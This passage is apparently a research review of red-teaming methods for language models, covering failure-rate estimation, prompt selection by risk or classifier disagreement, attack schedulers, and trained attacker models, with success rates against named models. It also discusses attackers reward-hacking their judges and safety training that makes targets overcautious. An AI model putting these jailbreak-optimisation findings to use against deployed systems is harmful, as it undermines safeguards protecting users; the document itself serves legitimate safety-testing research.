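All these weights adjust the test results to represent the pool, so the estimate is the chance that a random prompt from the pool makes the model fail. An attacker could try more than once, and even if they picked at random, 100 prompts from the invented pool would give them a 96% chance of at least one failure.

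The team can reweight its results to match a different mix of prompts. If attackers took half their prompts from the disagreement region and half from the agreed-unsafe region, choosing at random within each, 55% of their attempts would succeed. But reweighting can't account for prompts that attackers write themselves, because those prompts had no chance of being selected for the test. A team that publishes a failure rate should therefore describe the pool of prompts it applies to and not present the rate as the chance that an attack will succeed.

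With a real model, an attacker can also resend a prompt that usually gets a safe response. If the prompt gets a harmful response once in 10,000 tries on average, a few tests will almost certainly miss it, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates such rates by applying importance weighting to responses instead of prompts. The method steers the model towards unsafe responses, samples from the altered model, and weights the results to recover the original model's failure rate. This gives a more accurate estimate than the same number of ordinary responses, and the advantage grows as harmful responses become rarer. A team could use it on prompts that an attacker is likely to repeat.

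## Experiments that choose which existing prompts to test

A direct test of the rule would choose prompts from one pool in three ways, with an equal budget for each: by disagreement between a pessimistic and an optimistic classifier, by highest predicted risk, and at random. Searches of arXiv found no such experiment, though software-testing research or unpublished work may include one. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some experiments choose tests by predicted risk or past results, and others use uncertainty or disagreement to choose training examples for safety classifiers.

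### Finding hidden failures by predicted risk

The most relevant experiment on real safety prompts is the AIRBench study by Broadwater and Broadwater. They wanted to know which prompts deserve more testing after passing every time in a first run. Each of the 5,694 prompts got five responses in the first run and 150 in a separate second run. A prompt that passed all five times but failed at least once in the second run counts as a hidden failure.

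Qwen 2.5 7B had 790 hidden failures among the 4,923 prompts that passed the first run (16.0%), and Gemma 3n E4B had 214 among 5,610 (3.8%). The share of unsafe responses hardly changed between runs (7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen). So five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the failure rate but not to show which prompts can fail.

The predictor combines many small decision trees, trained on the results of the first run. Its inputs are an embedding (1,024 numbers that represent the prompt's meaning) and 35 simple measures of the text, such as length and readability. It scored each prompt without training on results from any other prompt with the same intent, so it couldn't succeed just by matching near-copies. Broadwater and Broadwater took the highest-scoring tenth of the prompts and counted the hidden failures among them.

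For Qwen, 201 of the top 493 prompts were hidden failures, compared with about 79 expected from a random choice. For Gemma, 40 of the top 561 were hidden failures, compared with about 21 expected. At 150 responses per prompt, ranking reduced the number of responses needed to find each hidden failure from about 940 to 370 for Qwen and from about 3,900 to 2,100 for Gemma. These figures exclude the 28,470 responses from the first run, which is more than nine times a budget of 3,000 tests.

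The table compares several ways of choosing the top tenth by how many hidden failures they found relative to random choice.

| How the prompts were chosen | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision trees, embedding and text measures | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Decision trees, text measures only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
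| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text measures | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The two nearest-neighbour rules need no trained predictor, yet they came close to the best result. For Qwen, the better of the two found 190 hidden failures, compared with the best result of 201, a gap that chance could easily explain. Much of the gain therefore seems to arise because failing prompts tend to resemble one another, and the disagreement rule depends on the same resemblance.

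Failures share different features in different models. Text measures alone worked very well for Qwen but barely beat chance for Gemma, while choosing the longest prompts helped with Gemma and hurt with Qwen. The predictor also had much less to learn from with Gemma, because only 84 prompts failed in the first run, about a ninth as many as with Qwen. It would have even fewer failures to learn from with models that fail less often than Gemma.

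The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, so most ranked lower. On StrongREJECT, a smaller benchmark of 313 prompts, the top tenth for Qwen without a safety instruction contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, compared with about two expected by chance.

Errors by the automated judge are a bigger worry. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 80.0% of them. The judge missed 23 of the 96 responses that the researcher counted as failures and flagged 17 of the other 104. Failures make up nearly half of this sample, so it can't represent the full runs, where the judge's false-alarm rate must be far lower. But a single flagged response out of 150 is enough to create a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged just one safe response in 1,000, about 14% of safe prompts would appear to have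 one. Gemma's rate was only 3.8%, so the judge did not wrongly flag its responses that often. It may have done so with Qwen's, and then the ranking would partly predict which prompts lead to judging errors.

### Combining risk with uncertainty

Ranking prompts by predicted risk leaves out the uncertainty in each prediction. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) accounts for this by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far and using it to choose the next batch from a pool of prompts. The method also adjusts the weight it gives to variety based on how similar the failures found so far are to one another.

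*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a better-informed Gaussian process, trained on other models' past results. For each prompt, the process gives an expected failure score μ and a standard deviation σ. To look for failures, *ProEval* keeps only the prompts with μ + βσ ≥ λ, where λ is the failure threshold, and tests the one with the largest σ.

If β is positive, the first step keeps every prompt that a pessimistic classifier would label unsafe. The second step favours the prompts with the widest bounds, which an optimistic classifier would often label safe. ProEval's choices may therefore overlap heavily with the prompts on which the two classifiers disagree, although it can also test prompts that both label unsafe. If β is 0, ProEval considers only prompts that are at least as likely to fail as to pass.

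Huang and colleagues tested this search on reasoning questions, not on safety. Each method had 100 tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning, 48.0% of ProEval's choices made the model fail, compared with 17.3% of random ones. On school maths problems, the figures were 30.0% and 7.0%. ProEval also found its first failure after three or four tests, while random choice took about nine to twelve. ProEval's failures were slightly less varied, with diversity scores of 0.54 and 0.55 on the two tasks, compared with 0.59 on both for random choice.

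On the fixed pools, ProEval compared its selections only with random choice, so the results can't show whether picking the most uncertain of the likely failures is better than picking the likeliest. When ProEval's selections served as examples for a model that writes new questions, 27.7% of the new maths problems made the target fail, compared with 6.3% when the examples were chosen randomly. This experiment has the same gap because it didn't test the likeliest failures as examples.

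ProEval's other task is to estimate how often a model fails, and some of the data for this task did concern safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge whether content was harmful, and it failed when it disagreed with human labels. Huang and colleagues tested 1% of each dataset and measured how many percentage points the estimated failure rate was from the true rate. Comparing three versions separates the benefit of using other models' results from the benefit of choosing the tests well.

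| Dataset | Random tests only | Random tests plus other models' results | Chosen tests plus other models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (images) | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

On average, nearly four fifths of the improvement came from the other models' results, before any deliberate choice of tests. Choosing the tests helped on two of the four safety datasets and made almost no difference on the other two. None of the improvement came from adapting the choice of tests to the results, because this version picks the tests that most reduce the estimate's variance. In a Gaussian process, that reduction doesn't depend on the test results, so a team could list all the tests in advance.

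Huang and colleagues found that using past results from a badly matched model could increase the error by up to 100 times. They therefore group models by their performance on other benchmarks, use only results from the target model's group, and give no estimate if that group is too small.

### When past results stop being a good guide

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) separates prior knowledge from feedback more directly. Its pool contains 30 published attack methods, which are ways of rewriting or disguising a harmful request. For each request, a scheduler decides which attacks to try first and stops after one success or five attempts. The paper compares four schedulers:

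- A fixed ranking orders the attacks by their past success rates on 50 other requests.
- A guided ranking gives a language model those rates, along with descriptions of the attacks and the target, and asks it to order the attacks for each request.
- Thompson sampling starts from the past rates and updates them after each request. It draws a random success rate for every attack from the range that the evidence allows, then tries the attacks in order of those draws, so an attack with little evidence sometimes gets an early turn.
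- A combined scheduler adjusts the guided ranking according to the results so far.

The table gives the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within five attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence. Without past results, the fixed ranking is a random order.

| Scheduler | With past results | Without past results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 77% | 19% |
| Guided ranking | 79% | 55% |
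| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 64% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 61% |

Past results raised the fixed ranking's success rate by 58 percentage points. Feedback during testing added 45 points when the team had no past results, but less than one point when it did. The two are thus largely substitutes, and a team that already has good records of similar tests has little to gain from adapting as it goes.

Adapting can even lower the success rate when the records are good. On the first attempt, Thompson sampling succeeded less often than the fixed ranking against DeepSeek-V4-Pro (86.2% versus 92.0%) and Gemma 4 26B (49.8% versus 59.0%), probably because it keeps trying attacks whose success rates are still uncertain. It succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 (43.2% versus 36.0%).

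Feedback becomes more useful when the defences change. The paper added three kinds of defence to GPT-5.2 but kept the past results from tests without them. A guard model that filters requests caused the largest change. The attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and another rose from seventh place to first. The fixed ranking's success rate fell to 19%, while Thompson sampling reached 25.4%, the guided ranking 28% and the combined scheduler 34.6%. The paper did not try a random order against the defended model, so it is unclear whether the outdated ranking was still better than a random one.

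A fixed pair of safety classifiers is also trained on data from past tests, so it can go out of date in the same way when the developer retrains the target model or adds a filter. These results suggest that retraining the pair between rounds of testing matters most when the target is unlike earlier ones.

### Choosing texts to train a safety classifier

Research on content moderation has used uncertainty, and more recently disagreement, to choose which examples people or stronger models should label. This work aims to improve the classifier, and the rule is likewise best used to learn where the boundary lies.

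*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system. Some kinds of harmful text were so rare in OpenAI's traffic that random samples contained hardly any. The team therefore combined random texts with texts that had a high predicted risk and texts that the classifier scored closest to 0.5.

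To test this mixture, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 texts from real use and chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts chosen with the mixture were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Violent or threatening hate speech was 22 times as common in the chosen texts as in the random ones. The classifier trained on the chosen texts also improved more in every category than one trained on random texts.

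The experiment did not test the three kinds of sample separately, so uncertainty may have contributed little to the gain. If the classifier's scores were accurate, about half of the texts scored near 0.5 would be undesired, as would more than half of those with high scores. Most of the 40% could have come from either group.

OpenAI instead used disagreement to find wrong labels. The team split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to flag every text in the other half whose label contradicted the model's prediction. If more than 30% of an audited sample of these were mislabelled, people relabelled all the flagged texts. When a classifier disagrees with a label, the mistake may therefore be the judge's rather than the classifier's.

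*Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) compared selecting posts by uncertainty alone with other methods. The classifier sorted Reddit posts into five kinds of sensitive situation, such as self-harm and emergencies, plus a harmless category. Each method chose 100 posts from a pool of about 11,000 over five rounds, a person labelled them, and a language model wrote five variations of each. The table gives F1 scores on a test set of 2,700 posts.

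| How the posts were chosen | The classifier that guided the choice | Best classifier (RoBERTa) | Average of five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.7 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| Most uncertain | 63.2 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| Most representative of the pool | 66.1 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Most uncertain within each cluster | 66.3 | 71.6 | 67.7 |

Choosing posts by uncertainty alone did not beat random choice for the classifier whose uncertainty guided the selection, and the average gain across the five classifiers was small. Dividing the pool into clusters first and taking the most uncertain posts from each did better. It also produced 30 training examples about emergencies, the rarest category, compared with 24 for uncertainty alone and 12 for random choice. A likely reason is that the most uncertain posts tend to resemble one another, so labelling them all wastes some effort. The most contested prompts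 in a red team's pool could also resemble one another. However, each method produced only one training set, and another run could easily shift these scores by a point or two.

*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the proposed rule, though it uses images and selects examples for a classifier instead of tests for a target model. A language model describes scenes near the boundary of a written safety policy, and an image generator draws them. The classifier and three AI raters label each image. An image goes into a "hard" pool if all three raters contradict the classifier or if the raters disagree with one another.

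For each new image, the method finds the four most similar images in the pool and adds them, with their labels, to the classifier's prompt. Liu and colleagues compared 50 hard examples with 350 ordinary ones sampled without regard to disagreement. The table gives the share of 872 unsafe test images that each classifier missed. These rates are high because the test set contains only images that an older model got wrong.

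| Examples added to the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 72.8% |
| Four from the 350 ordinary ones | 29.7% | 60.7% |
| Four from the 50 hard ones | 24.5% | 51.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash caught about 45 more unsafe images with the hard examples than with the ordinary ones. That is roughly 2.4 standard errors, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain it. But Liu and colleagues built each pool only once and had no pool of 50 ordinary examples for comparison. The difference in pool size may not matter much, because on a subset of 98 unsafe images, four random examples from both pools did as well as the four most similar ordinary ones.

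The hard examples might also have made the classifier stricter without making it more accurate. The test set had only 46 safe images, all of which the older model had wrongly flagged. Based on the published precision figures, Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 20 of them with the hard examples and 18 with the ordinary ones. This is little evidence of extra strictness, but 46 images are too few to be sure.

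The benefit also varied a lot between models. Hard examples from a pool built with an older set of Gemini models reduced Gemini 3 Flash's misses only from 41.3% to 40.5%. With the newer pool, Gemini 2.5 Flash's misses fell only from 72.6% to 70.4%.

Most of the disagreements weren't clear mistakes by the classifier. In one run of 392 proposed images, all three raters contradicted the classifier on only seven and disagreed with one another on 38. After reading one another's arguments, they agreed on 27 of those 38. The three raters were separate calls to the same model, so many of the splits may reflect that model's inconsistency more than any gap in the policy. Two human experts disagreed on 24 of 100 images chosen this way and on 17 of 100 ordinary ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

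### How the three signals differ

Ranking prompts by predicted risk, by one predictor's uncertainty, or by disagreement between predictors can select different prompts to test. Suppose a team has two predictors that each estimate the chance that a prompt will make the target model fail, and it trusts both equally. The entropy of their average prediction measures the total uncertainty about the outcome. This total is the average entropy of the two predictions plus a term for their disagreement, which is zero when the predictions are the same.

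| The two predictions | Average risk | Total uncertainty (bits) | Part from disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% and 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2% and 2% | 2% | 0.14 | 0 |

A team that ranks by risk starts with the first row. A team that uses one predictor's uncertainty starts with the second row and tests the third late, because a prediction of 5% or 95% looks confident on its own. A team that uses disagreement starts with the third row but has no reason to test the second, which could include prompts that reliably fail half the time. All three methods rank the last row lowest, so none of them helps find failures that both predictors confidently miss.

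A single model's uncertainty is useful only if its probabilities are reliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the most accurate guard models it compared but ranked lower on how well their probabilities matched outcomes. A score near 50% from such a model is weak evidence that the prompt is borderline.

Two guard models can disagree even if neither gives a probability, but often they disagree only because one is stricter. In the same comparison, WildGuard flagged 23% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", while Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%, so the two must disagree on at least 18% of such prompts. A red team that followed the rule with this pair would send the prompts they disagree on to the target model, which could answer most of them helpfully without doing harm.

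Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error when the models are too alike. In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026), three models that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms all started from the same pretrained model. Their disagreement correlated only weakly with their errors, and choosing training examples by disagreement about energy gave worse force predictions than choosing at random. Guard models fine-tuned from one language model also share a starting point, though results for molecules may not carry over to prompts.

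How a team builds its committee can therefore matter as much as whether it uses one. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) forms a committee from every small decision tree that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and gives more weight to trees that fit better. This committee learned faster than committees made by randomly varying the training data or features, especially when the labels were moderately noisy. It is close to a version space that tolerates wrong labels. A red team could build such a committee using a few dozen features of its prompts, but not from neural guard models.

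The three signals could first be compared on real safety prompts without new tests of a target model, because Broadwater and Broadwater's second run recorded 150 judged responses for every prompt. Anyone with those records could train two failure predictors on the first run, take the 493 prompts on which the predictors disagree most, and count the hidden failures. For Qwen, the result would have to differ from the risk ranking's 41% by about six percentage points to rule out chance. To compare how well each selection rule's prompts help a predictor learn the boundary, they could retrain a predictor on each set and measure its error on the remaining prompts.

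## Experiments with attackers that adapt

A red team can train a language model, the attacker, to write new prompts instead of choosing from existing ones. Learning theorists would call these new prompts membership queries. A classifier scores the target model's answer to each prompt for harm, and a high score makes the attacker more likely to write similar prompts. This loop repeats many thousands of times.

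Yun and colleagues give a formula for what this loop should ideally produce. The attacker would write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here p(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt, r(x) is the average harm score of the target's answers (from 0 to 1), and β controls how much the score matters. At the paper's setting of β = 0.1, a prompt that always succeeds gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally natural prompt that never does. Two unrelated attacks that always succeed and are equally natural get equal weight, so the ideal attacker would use both.

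Trained attackers usually fall short of this ideal. Once one kind of prompt works, the attacker mostly writes variations on it, and each success reinforces the habit until it never tries other kinds, a failure called mode collapse. In one of Yun and colleagues' samples, the attacker asked the same question about secure networks six times in almost the same words. An attacker trained to seek variety kept asking where somebody lives. Its prompts still scored as fairly diverse on the usual measure, which compares sentence embeddings, so Yun and colleagues also measured how widely the prompts were spread over 11 categories of harm.

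### Removing the reward for old successes

*Active Attacks* deals with mode collapse by changing the target model during the search:

1. The attacker trains against the target for 1,000 steps, and the system stores every prompt that succeeds.
2. The target learns to refuse the stored prompts through a short round of safety training.
3. The attacker returns to its initial state and starts again against the retrained target.

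The full run has five rounds of attack, with safety training between rounds. After each retraining, the old prompts earn almost no reward, so the attacker has to search for different ones. It therefore tends to find the easy failures first and the harder ones later.

Yun and colleagues compared *Active Attacks* with five other sources of attack prompts. Two of these, showing a model five example attacks and fine-tuning it on existing attacks, involved no trial and error. The other three used reinforcement learning. REINFORCE makes rewarded prompts more likely, PPO with a novelty bonus also rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones, and GFlowNet trains the attacker towards the formula above. *Active Attacks* used GFlowNet within each round. All the reinforcement-learning methods had the same number of scored prompts.

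To compare the methods, Yun and colleagues trained a copy of the target to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method, then attacked it with prompts from all six. The table shows averages over four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the prompts used in safety training | GFlowNet prompts blocked | *Active Attacks* prompts blocked | Average over all six attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
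| No safety training | 3.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% |
| Five examples | 19.0% | 17.3% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning on existing attacks | 25.6% | 23.3% | 55.8% |
| REINFORCE | 62.9% | 45.0% | 81.5% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 60.8% | 51.5% | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| *Active Attacks* | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The periodic safety training added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, a reported increase of about 6%. The method also trades a little success for variety, with 89% of its prompts succeeding against the original targets, compared with 97% of GFlowNet's.

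The paper's headline result, a more than 400-fold improvement over GFlowNet, comes from the smallest target. There, *Active Attacks* succeeded against the GFlowNet-trained copy 31.28% of the time, and GFlowNet succeeded against the other copy 0.07% of the time. Because 0.07% is only about two prompts over three runs, the ratio could easily have been very different. Averaged over the four targets, the two rates are 28% and 0.24%. The 28% rate is the more useful figure, though it varied a lot between runs.

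The near-perfect defence rates may also be partly due to overcautious targets, because a model that refused everything would block every attack. Yun and colleagues found that scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless questions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a target against each other, and guards against overcaution by letting the attacker also win if the target refuses a harmless prompt.

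Yun and colleagues also didn't train a new attacker against the final target. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran this harder test in *Jailbreak-Zero*, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They retrained their attacker after each round of safety training, and its success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4% over two rounds. Their attacker was much larger, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but blocking attacks already found is clearly easier than blocking an attacker that keeps learning.

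### Active learning without disagreement

Yun and colleagues say that active learning inspired their method, but the method has no version space and never compares two classifiers. It is active only in the broad sense that earlier results determine which prompts come next. Like CAL, it avoids redundant tests, but it does so by repairing the target so that known failures stop happening.

A team therefore has to be able to retrain the target, which rules out models it can reach only through a paid service. The later rounds also test a modified model, although the 89% success rate shows that most of the resulting prompts work on the original too. The method gives no guarantee about what it has missed. The variety of the prompts levelled off after five rounds, but the target may still have had failures that the attacker could not find.

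A run also tests far more prompts than people could judge, so the judge has to be automated. With 5,000 steps and batches of 128, a run can score up to 640,000 prompts, more than 200 times the budget of 3,000 in the invented example.

### Rewarding exploration

Other methods adapt what they try without changing the target. Many treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far.

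*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten versions of an attacker, each for a different style, such as slang or role play. During testing, a bandit algorithm picks the style for each attempt based on how the target has responded so far. One version of the bandit, UCB, gives seldom-tried styles a bonus, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues' search did for neglected groups. The other, ε-greedy, picks a random style 10% of the time and otherwise uses the one that has worked best so far.

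Exploration led to fewer early successes but more successes over repeated attempts. On GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on the first attempt for 29.8% of requests, compared with 48.2% for Atoxia, a trained attacker that doesn't adapt to the target. Within ten attempts, the UCB version succeeded on 93.3% of requests, compared with 82.4% for Atoxia.

The bandit accounts for only part of the improvement. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first-attempt success rate was 38.5% with neither the bandit nor the special training, 50.9% with the bandit alone, 55.8% with the training alone and 58.7% with both. With 104 test requests, adding the bandit to the trained attackers produced only three more first-attempt successes. It also reduced the variety of attacks from 0.98 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means using all ten styles equally often.

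The two bandits that Ziakas and colleagues tested often differed in which styles they used most. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, UCB used historical scenarios most (35% of attempts), while ε-greedy used uncommon dialects for 71%. Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles a bandit uses most reveal a model's particular weaknesses, but a bandit that mostly repeats its best style may settle on one that happened to succeed early.

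*Red-Bandit* trained its attackers by rewarding prompts that a guard model classified as unsafe, without running the target. Surprisingly, in a larger experiment this worked better than rewarding harmful responses, with success rates of 56% versus 46% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% versus 76% on Qwen3 8B. Training also took 24 hours instead of 42. However, every attack started from a harmful request, so the result doesn't show that a guard model can pick out failures in a mixed pool. Some of the test requests had also appeared in the training data.

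*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the bandit idea to a much larger set of choices. It combines about 50,000 harmful requests with about 13,000 tactics, giving over 600 million pairs. A small neural network predicts how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. In each trial, the system uses Thompson sampling, as in the scheduling experiments, to pick one of 500 random pairs, and an attacker model writes a prompt from it.

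One setting controls how much weight the uncertainty gets. Zymet and colleagues compared random pairing with two versions, a cautious one that explores more and an aggressive one that exploits known successes. Each method had 10,000 trials per target.

| Target | Method | Success rate | Different requests among the successes | Average similarity of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 0.271 |
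| Mistral 7B | More exploration | 36.3% | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| Mistral 7B | Less exploration | 56.7% | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3 70B | More exploration | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3 70B | Less exploration | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.352 |

On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had 4,500 successes but used each successful request more than four times on average. The exploring version had about a third as many successes, but they covered a quarter more requests. A team would therefore choose the exploring version to learn how many kinds of request are dangerous, and the aggressive version if it only counts failures. Both versions had more successes and covered more requests than random pairing, which is good evidence that adapting helps when the set of choices is this large.

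Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, look for wrong answers to questions with checkable answers instead of unsafe responses. Their method, ProbeLLM, builds a tree in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. To decide which question to build on next, it computes

p + β√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of questions already built on this one, p is the share of them that the target got wrong, N is the number built on its parent, and β now sets the weight of exploration. With β = 1 and N = 100, a question that led to six errors in ten tries scores 1.28, and one that led to one error in three tries scores 1.57. The search would therefore return to the less explored question. It also divides its budget between jumping to new topics and making small changes to existing questions.

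Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on which of five benchmarks supplied the starting questions. With the same model writing the questions, it got 38% to 67% wrong for AutoDetect, an earlier method, and 35% to 46% wrong for PAIR, which refines prompts step by step. ProbeLLM's failures also formed 19 clusters, compared with four for failures from the existing benchmarks, although the clusters held about 240 failures in total in both cases. It is less clear that exploration caused the gain, because the error rate had no consistent relationship with the share of the budget spent on new topics.

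### Writing many prompts at once

The simplest form of *Jailbreak-Zero* uses an attacker that doesn't adapt. A large model reads a description of the harm and writes thousands of prompts in parallel, and the system keeps the ones that work. Hu and colleagues compared this with PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which use feedback to improve their prompts, and allowed each method the same number of calls to the attacker model.

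| Method | Requests with a success, GPT-4o | Requests with a success, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak-Zero* | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 37.5% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 28.0% |

Feedback still mattered, but most of it came from models other than the target. In the main experiment, the system wrote 1,000 prompts per request and ran each one ten times on two small open models. It then tried only the best 30 on the target. This could suit a red team that can run few judged tests on its target, provided that prompts that succeed on the small models also succeed on the target. In a separate comparison of five open models, between 61% and 89% of the prompts that succeeded on one also succeeded on another.

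The adaptive version fine-tunes the attacker to prefer successful prompts over unsuccessful ones. The next table covers 14 categories of harm, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. A prompt counts as a success if it produced a harmful response all five times it was tried, and a category counts as covered if more than 10% of its prompts succeeded.

| Attacker | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category | Resemblance to real users' prompts |
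|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Same, with near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Same, also favouring natural wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Fine-tuning on successes alone raised the success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics, a mild form of mode collapse. Removing near-duplicates from the training data almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. A team can therefore get much of the benefit of exploration without a bandit or a changing target.

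### Attackers that exploit the scorer

All these methods reward high scores, which can be wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting gaps or quirks in a measured objective to improve it without improving the intended outcome. A random sample contains a scorer's errors at their natural rate, but an attacker that learns from the scores will seek them out.

Yun and colleagues' formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the scorer always flags one kind of harmless answer, while a genuine attack succeeds half the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal attacker would write the harmless kind e⁵ (about 148) times as often as an equally natural genuine attack.

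*Active Attacks* lists questions about the treatment for tetanus and Spanish laws against assault among its successful attacks. The scorer, Llama Guard 2, placed both under "specialized advice". Safety training then teaches the target to refuse such questions. This removes the false reward, so the attacker moves on, but it also makes the target less useful.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case outside red-teaming, in which an optimiser raised its score by filling explanations with words that the judge scored highly. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set. A team that checks its judge on a few familiar examples could easily trust it too much.

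The main protection is to measure success with a judge that was not used in the search. The five studies did this to very different degrees.

| Study | What guided the search | What measured success |
|---|---|---|
| *Active Attacks* | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 2 |
| *Red-Bandit* | Llama Guard | A list of refusal phrases; the HarmBench classifier |
| Adaptive instruction composition | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 2; the HarmBench classifier in one experiment |
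| ProbeLLM | GPT-5.2, using checked answers | The same, plus a human audit |
| *Jailbreak-Zero*, harm categories | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 |
| *Jailbreak-Zero*, closed models | The HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o |

Yun and colleagues also ran their method with a different scorer, HarmAug-Guard, but they didn't use either scorer to recheck the attacks that succeeded under the other. The reported success rate, 87.35% with a margin of 0.15, is the same as in another experiment in the paper, so it may be a copying error.

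Ziakas and colleagues argue that their independent measures show no sign of reward hacking. But one of those measures, a list of refusal phrases, counts any answer without such a phrase as a success, even a useless one. They also excluded GPT-4o's verdicts because GPT-4o often rated attacks they counted as successful as safe. In their example of what they consider a mistake, the target had written a generic plan for researching car theft and its prevention, so GPT-4o's verdict seems defensible.

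Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may have made errors. In their test with the HarmBench classifier, they succeeded on 100% of requests for Mistral 7B and 93.4% for Llama 3 70B, but they allowed up to 150 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, independently each time, would have a 95% chance of reporting at least one false success in 150 attempts. The same problem affects *Jailbreak-Zero* less severely, because it allows 30 attempts. It also requires five harmful responses out of five, which removes many random errors, but an answer that the scorer always misjudges would still pass.

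Comparing answers with known correct ones, as ProbeLLM does, is a much better safeguard, but few safety questions have a single correct answer. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) took a more practical approach, checking its results with a separate GPT-4o judge and with human ratings, which agreed substantially with the automatic scores. Even so, it calls reward hacking a fundamental challenge and suggests using several scorers. A person could also recheck 100 randomly chosen successes to estimate the share that are genuine to within about ten percentage points.

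### Two classifiers as the reward

None of these five studies used disagreement between classifiers to guide the attacker, but a team could train a pessimistic and an optimistic predictor of the target's failures and reward the attacker for prompts on which they disagree. The team would retrain both predictors after each batch of judged tests. They would come to agree about the prompts already explored, and the reward for those prompts would fall, much as it does in *Active Attacks*. Without retraining, the reward would never fall, and the attacker could settle on a single kind of prompt on which the predictors disagree. The method would also work on closed models because it leaves the target unchanged.

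The attacker would also learn to produce disagreement, which doesn't always indicate a failure. Two predictors can disagree about strange text because neither was trained on anything like it. The p(x) term in Yun and colleagues' formula discourages such text but doesn't rule it out. If the two predictors were a strict and a loose harm classifier, the attacker would specialise in cases that the policy leaves unclear. With either kind of pair, it would get no reward for prompts that both classify as unsafe, even if those prompts caused most of the failures.

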